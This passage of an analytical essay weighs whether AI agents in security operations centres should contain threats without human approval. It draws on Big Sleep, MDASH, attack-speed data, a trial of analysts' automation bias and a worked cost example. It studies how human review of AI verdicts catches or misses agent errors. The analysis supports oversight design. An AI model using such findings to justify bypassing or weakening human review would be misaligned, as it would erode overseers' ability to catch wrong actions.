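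The newest official view is closer to deSouza's. Zorz (2026), in *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security*, interviewed Chris Betz, Google Cloud's CISO, in November. Betz said that approving every defensive action was an old habit that had aged poorly, because automated attackers now move through networks in minutes. He wants automated actions that a person can understand in 60 seconds and reverse in 30.

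That standard is demanding and useful for any one action, but it is hard to apply to every verdict. A SOC with 4,484 alerts a day would need nearly 75 hours of reading to spend 60 seconds on each verdict. People would have to choose which ones to check, and a wrong dismissal that nobody checks will not be reversed.

The idea of an autonomous SOC mostly extends the 2021 model of how much authority automation should have. Ghanizada and Chuvakin already wanted automation to close alerts and start repairs while people audited the results, and the final stage they described in 2022 was systems that run without people. Betz wants the same audit done faster.

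But the automation has changed since 2022, when Chuvakin and Ghanizada advised having colleagues review a playbook's logic before it runs. WendyWillner acknowledges that agents are less predictable. Google places agents inside fixed playbooks, so people can review the list of possible actions in advance, but not the agent's judgement in choosing among them.

The work left to people has changed more. In 2021, analysts were supposed to escape routine alerts by becoming engineers who wrote detection rules, and in 2022 Chuvakin and Ghanizada still described threat hunting as manual by design. Google now has agents in preview for both tasks. Betz expects junior analysts to set policy, decide how much risk to accept, verify what the agents do and test them with simulated attacks. But senior staff have traditionally done much of that work, and they learned it by working through alerts.

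Chuvakin's rant against the humanless SOC argues that site reliability engineers try to automate themselves out of a job, but the work never runs out because people have to do the automating. This argument was stronger when only people could write the rules, since an agent that writes, installs and tests them itself can do some of the automating.

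## When human approval helps: evidence from bug hunting, fast attacks and error

Google and Microsoft also use AI agents to look for software flaws before attackers find them. This work is a useful comparison with the SOC because a person who doubts an agent's report of a flaw can usually test it.

### Results that a person can check

Google's bug-hunting agent, Big Sleep, is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, the company's team of vulnerability researchers. In 2024 it found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (Google Project Zero, 2024) describes the search. Attackers often exploit flaws similar to ones that developers have already fixed, so the team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent each remaining change with its description. The agent then searched the current code for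 related problems that the developers had missed.

On the successful run, the agent investigated a possible flaw in how SQLite handled certain conditions in database queries. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent looked for a built-in feature to use instead and wrote a new query. The query crashed SQLite, but through a slightly different bug from the one the agent was looking for. The agent then traced the crash to a function that mishandled column numbers. SQLite normally numbers columns from zero, but uses −1 for the row's own identifier. The function treated −1 as an ordinary column number and could therefore write data outside the memory set aside for it, an error that an attacker could probably have exploited.

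The query that triggered the crash was one line long, so the researchers could confirm the crash by running it themselves. They reported the flaw in early October to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. The team also tried fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs, but it didn't find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. They thought a fuzzer built for that target, however, would probably have done at least as well as the agent.

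In July 2025 Google announced a more urgent find. Big Sleep had discovered another memory flaw in SQLite before attackers could exploit it. According to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025), the flaw affected every version before 3.50.2, so users had to update to be safe.

Google DeepMind's CodeMender, announced in October 2025, also writes the repairs. At launch, Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it to the project that maintained the code. Checking a repair takes more work than confirming a crash. Rerunning the query that caused the crash shows whether the patch stopped it, but a reviewer also has to check whether the patch broke something else.

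Microsoft's equivalent of Big Sleep is MDASH, which coordinates more than 100 specialised agents. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes how some agents look for possible flaws, others argue for and against each one, and a final group tries to build an input that triggers it. Microsoft's engineers used MDASH to find 16 of the Windows vulnerabilities fixed in the May 2026 patches. In a test on a private driver with 21 planted flaws, MDASH found them all and raised no false alarms.

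Microsoft's most advertised score is MDASH's 96% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities. In May, MDASH scored 88.45% on the benchmark's default setting, which supplies the vulnerable code and a general description of the flaw, so it was reproducing known flaws rather than discovering new ones. The 96% came in July with a new model and is an "any-crash" score. Microsoft explains in a footnote that an input counts if it crashes the program through any vulnerability, known or new, so MDASH can get credit without reproducing the described flaw. It is unclear whether the May score used the same rule, so part of the improvement may come from a more generous count. Both scores count only inputs that actually crashed a program.

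Nothing comparable to a crash in bug hunting can confirm that an alert is harmless. If the agent finds no signs of an attack, there may have been no attack, the search may have been badly written, or the relevant log may never have arrived. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, gives the example of a suspicious program on a network whose traffic log is missing. Without that log, the agent cannot know whether the program contacted an outside server, even with a better language model.

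This happens often. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five AI approaches to triage on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which were attacks. Depending on the approach, between 97 and 208 of the attack investigations included at least one search that returned nothing, and when an investigation retrieved no records at all, the agent often dismissed the attack. All five approaches missed the same 26 attacks. The researchers then built a system that retrieved some records before deciding on any attack alert, and it passed 23 of those 26 to analysts. Better searching can therefore prevent many wrong dismissals, but the researchers could count them only because they already knew which alerts were attacks, and analysts in a working SOC don't know that.

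Bug hunting is also safer because finding a flaw changes nothing on a customer's live system. A false report wastes a few hours of a developer's time. The record of Big Sleep and MDASH is a good reason to let agents search code without supervision, but it provides little evidence about whether they should disable accounts unsupervised.

### How much time approval costs

When Microsoft released Perception in November 2026, it compared two phishing campaigns to show how fast attacks have become. One, a year earlier, used a criminal kit called EvilTokens and lasted about fourteen days. A similar, more recent campaign took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000.

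The earlier date is doubtful. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) puts the kit's first appearance in February 2026, only nine months before Microsoft's announcement. More importantly, two campaigns are too few to show a trend, and the length of a campaign is not the time any one SOC has to respond. For a single victim, the damage can start much sooner. EvilTokens included an AI assistant that read a stolen mailbox and worked out who in the company could move money, so an intruder in the accounts employee's mailbox would need less than 85 minutes to find something to steal.

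Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* claims that AI has cut the time attackers need to steal data, find passwords and move between computers from days to minutes. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, also quotes the report as saying that none of the methods are new. The report attributes much of the damage to accounts with too much permanent access. Removing that access would slow an intruder without requiring hurried human approvals.

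Criminal groups increasingly specialise, with one group breaking in and passing the access to another, which may then install ransomware. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports data from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's preferred malware during the break-in, which accounts for much of the fall. The 22 seconds is therefore not the time from break-in to damage, but a SOC can no longer assume it has hours to deal with a minor infection before a second group has access.

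Other attacks are slow. Mandiant found that the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, largely because of long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false pretences. If a spy has been on the network for two weeks, waiting another half hour for approval rarely matters. These figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), but they cover only organisations that called in Mandiant, and those organisations may have had worse breaches than most.

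At the median times in Canale's simulation, automatic containment and human review would both have been too slow to beat a 22-second hand-off, but both would have acted within an 85-minute campaign. The gap of about 20 minutes between them holds only if someone is there to review the alert. Canale drew the delays from a working-hours schedule, in which people reviewed 76 alerts a day, compared with 6 under automatic containment. In a SOC without a night shift, an approval request that arrives at 2 a.m. could wait until morning, and an agent allowed to act alone at night would then save hours.

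Tests of how well AI can attack do not settle whether human approval is too slow. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated company network. The network had no active defenders, so the result cannot show whether a defender who needed human approval would have acted too late.

### What reviewers catch

Waiting for approval is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches errors. Antipov's article opens by claiming that analysts who had been told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without it. The numbers match a trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, which is almost certainly the source. For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each of them 25 emails that the company's employees had reported.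 A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had labelled malicious at the front of the queue, and knew roughly how accurate it was. The remaining 59 received their emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono had to invent some. To create a wrong "not malicious" verdict, Bono took a malicious email, reversed the agent's verdict and added a believable justification for the new verdict. Each queue contained one such email and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict.

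When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. With one such email per person, that is about 26 of 56 people, against 9 of 52. The miss rate was roughly three times as high, but only when the agent wrongly cleared the email. When the agent correctly flagged an attack, 88% of the analysts agreed, and the control group identified 82% of the same kind of email, a difference that could easily be chance.

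The verdict may not explain the whole gap. The wrongly cleared email always came after the first five in the sorted queue, among 19 harmless ones, while the control group saw its emails in random order. Some analysts may have been paying less attention by then. The group with a sorted queue and no verdicts could help separate the effect of the verdict from that of the order, but Bono left that group out of the published comparison of these errors.

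Wrong "malicious" verdicts are more relevant to approving containment. 54% of the analysts accepted the agent's false verdict, but 48% of the control group made the same mistake unaided, so the analysts did not copy the agent much. Bono reasonably concludes that they were not rubber-stamping, but a reviewer who independently makes the same mistake about half the time offers little protection to an employee who is about to lose an account.

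Bono also concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with the agent anyway. Microsoft's product works this way, and the company's claim that analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails comes from the same trial. That figure measures malicious emails found per minute of analyst time and assumes the agent makes no mistakes. Skipping the cleared emails accounted for 83% of the gain. With a more error-prone agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the gain fell to about 3.1 times.

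The trial gives some idea of how many attacks such a policy would miss. Bono built the queues so that the agent caught 80% of malicious emails, close to what Microsoft had measured internally on large samples before the product's general release. An agent with that record closes one malicious email in five, and the control group missed about the same share, 21%. The agent was arguably about as good as a person working alone, and much cheaper.

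The case for never reviewing the cleared emails is weaker. Even after seeing the wrong verdict, 54% of analysts caught the attack that the agent had missed. Reviewing emails without seeing the verdict might catch more, since the control group caught 83%, which supports the blind review that Chuvakin recommends. Reading every cleared email would be expensive, but a SOC could do it for its most important accounts.

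Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when it is wrong, varies between groups of people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave West Point cadets and members of the American public an identification task with advice from an AI. When the task was easy and the advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of the cadets followed it, compared with 18.2% of the public. The task did not involve phishing, so the result does not show that cadets would make better analysts. A SOC should measure automation bias in its own reviewers, for example by occasionally putting known errors into the approval queue.

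### Ten thousand alerts

An invented example shows how these errors add up. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real attacks. Its agent catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless alerts. It therefore flags 95 attacks and 198 of the 9,900 harmless alerts, so about two thirds of the alerts it flags are harmless. It closes the other 9,707 alerts, including 5 attacks.

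The SOC could let the agent contain all 293 flagged cases by itself, or have a person review them first. The last row of the table assumes reviewers make mistakes at the rates in Bono's trial. Those rates come from emails and invented errors, so the row is only a rough illustration.

| Who decides on the flagged cases | Attacks contained | Innocent cases contained | Attacks left alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
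| The agent alone | 95, at once | 198 | 5 |
| A reviewer who makes no mistakes | 95, after a wait | 0 | 5 |
| A reviewer with the error rates in Bono's trial | about 84, after a wait | about 107 | about 16 |

A perfect reviewer would prevent all 198 wrong actions by reading 293 cases instead of 10,000, so approval is clearly worthwhile if the wait does little harm. A realistic reviewer would prevent about 91 of them, less than half, and would also wrongly dismiss about 11 real attacks that the agent had caught. Approval may still be worthwhile in that case, but the benefit is smaller.

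Approval is worth the wait if the wrong actions it prevents would do more harm than the delay. With a perfect reviewer, approval prevents 198 wrong actions but delays the response to 95 attacks. Leaving aside the analysts' time, the agent should act alone if delaying the response to an attack does more than about 2.1 times (198/95) as much harm as a wrong action in an innocent case.

The condition is easy to meet for deleting an email, because staff can easily restore it, and a phishing email left in forty mailboxes for half an hour may trick another employee into giving up a password. Disabling an ordinary account is a closer call, because the employee could lose a morning's work, but an intruder could use the delay to do harm, such as sending phishing emails to colleagues. At night, when a request might wait for hours, the agent probably should act without approval. A person should approve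 disabling the payroll program's account on payday, even if the attack is moving quickly, because one wrong action could leave the whole company unpaid. The SOC should make sure that somebody is awake to approve it.

The threshold also depends heavily on the agent's error rate. If the agent wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless alerts instead of 2%, it would take about 20 wrong actions, and letting it act alone would be justified if the delay did at least about a fifth as much harm as a wrong action. In Canale's simulation, 2 of the 16 automatic actions each day were wrong, including one that isolated an engineer who was working on an incident. That is a much smaller share than in the invented example, partly because the simulated company faced an unusually high number of attacks. At a company with few attacks, most of the same agent's actions could still be wrong.

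Requiring the agent to be more confident before it acts helps only modestly. When Canale raised the required confidence from 0.8 to 0.95, wrongful actions fell from 2 a day to 1.3, but total actions fell from 16 to 14, so most of the actions lost were correct ones. Canale recommends automatic action only where the agent is very confident and a mistake would have little effect. The second condition matters more, because a SOC can judge how much damage disabling an account would do without relying on the agent's confidence rating.

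Reviewing the flagged cases won't catch the five attacks that the agent closed. If the SOC rechecked 500 of the 9,707 closed alerts at random, it would have only about a 23% chance of including any of the five. Rechecking every closed alert would remove most of the reason for buying the agent, and analysts who could see its verdicts would still miss about two of the five, based on Bono's figures.
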